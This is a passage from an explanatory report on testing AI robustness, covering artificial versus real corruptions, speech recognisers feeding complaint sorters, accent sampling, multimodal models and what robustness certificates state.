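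Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph changed conditions. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in the real scores, and the figure for fog is only 12 per cent. A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose. If every model lost twice as much in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation between the losses would still be perfect. The company can use artificial damage to narrow its candidates for the mast inspector, but it should photograph some masts in real fog before choosing one.

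Test results may not hold for other equipment either. Traditional telephone lines remove sound above about 3,400 hertz, so a speech recogniser that does well on studio recordings can do badly on calls. The company needs to test with calls from the kinds of lines and phones its customers use.

Accents and places raise the problem of independence again. Suppose the company collects 2,000 short recordings from ten callers with a particular accent, and the recogniser works acceptably for all ten. The sample size is still only ten, because recordings of the same caller are not independent. The Wilson interval for zero failures in ten reaches 28 per cent, so the recogniser could still fail more than a quarter of callers with that accent.

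### Why text may come first

Some standards cover text but not images or speech, most likely because text is easier to work with. Lack of structure can't explain the difference, since text is unstructured too. A typed complaint contains the same characters whichever phone the customer used, and a tester can read and edit it without special equipment. Many companies also keep text in the same databases as their tables, for example as notes on a customer's account.

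Text is easier to specify and store than images and speech, but it is often harder to alter without changing the correct answer. Moderate blur doesn't change whether a mast in a photo is rusty, and background chatter doesn't change what a caller said, but replacing one word in a complaint can change which department should receive it. A committee could therefore reasonably start with text or with images and speech.

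In their paper, TEC's staff propose adding images, text and large language models to the fairness standard together, rather than moving from tables to text first. They make no such proposal for speech, although they note that the existing standard treats audio as a separate kind of data.

### Systems that begin with speech

Leaving speech for later causes the most trouble when a speech model feeds another model. Suppose the company extends its complaint sorter to phone calls. A speech recogniser transcribes each call, and the sorter reads the transcript. The sorter has already passed its tests on typed complaints, including the test with typing errors.

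In a hypothetical trial, the sorter classifies 94 per cent of calls correctly when the transcript preserves the reason for the call, and 30 per cent when it doesn't.

| | Quiet calls | Noisy calls |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that preserve the reason for the call | 98% | 80% |
| Correct department, transcript preserves the reason | 94% | 94% |
| Correct department, transcript loses the reason | 30% | 30% |
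| Correct department overall | 92.7% | 81.2% |

Noise reduces the accuracy of the whole system by 11.5 points, although the sorter hasn't changed. If a standard covered only text, the sorter could pass without anyone testing the recogniser that causes the loss.

The sorter's typing-error test doesn't cover this problem, because speech recognisers make different mistakes. A customer who mistypes "billing" usually produces a non-word that the sorter or a spelling checker can repair, but a recogniser tends to produce real words. If it turns "I can't get online" into "I can get online", the transcript looks normal and the sorter can't recover what the caller said.

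Testing the speech recogniser separately isn't enough either. In "I want to cancel my contract", transcribing "cancel" as "counsel" or "my" as "the" gives the same word error rate of 17 per cent (one word in six), but only the first error is likely to send the call to the wrong department. Multiplying the two models' accuracies can also mislead, because their errors may be correlated. For instance, unusual product names are hard to transcribe, and the sorter may depend on them.

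The company should therefore test the whole chain. It can mix noise into recorded calls, run the clean and noisy versions through both models, and count how often the noise changes the department. If it also runs the sorter on transcripts corrected by people, it can tell which model to improve. India's draft telecom rules could make such calls easier to find, because operators would have to keep a central database of AI incidents and related consumer complaints, according to Barik.

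Some systems take two kinds of data at once. A customer might send a photograph of the lights on a router with a written question, and a model might answer mostly from the question. It would then look robust to a blurred photograph because it hardly used the photograph. Saxena and colleagues check for this by removing the picture altogether:

visual gain = accuracy with the picture − accuracy without it

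One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 31.5 per cent of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the pictures and 24.4 per cent without them, a gain of only 7.1 points. Damaging the pictures raised its accuracy by about half a point on average. On MMBench, the same model gained 48.2 points from the pictures, and damaging them lowered its accuracy by as much as 26.3 points. The small losses on MMMU-Pro are therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles damaged pictures.

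Until a standard covers every type of input, a certificate should name the types the tester used. A buyer who reads "robust for typed complaints in German" on a complaint sorter's certificate would know that nobody has tested the sorter on phone calls.
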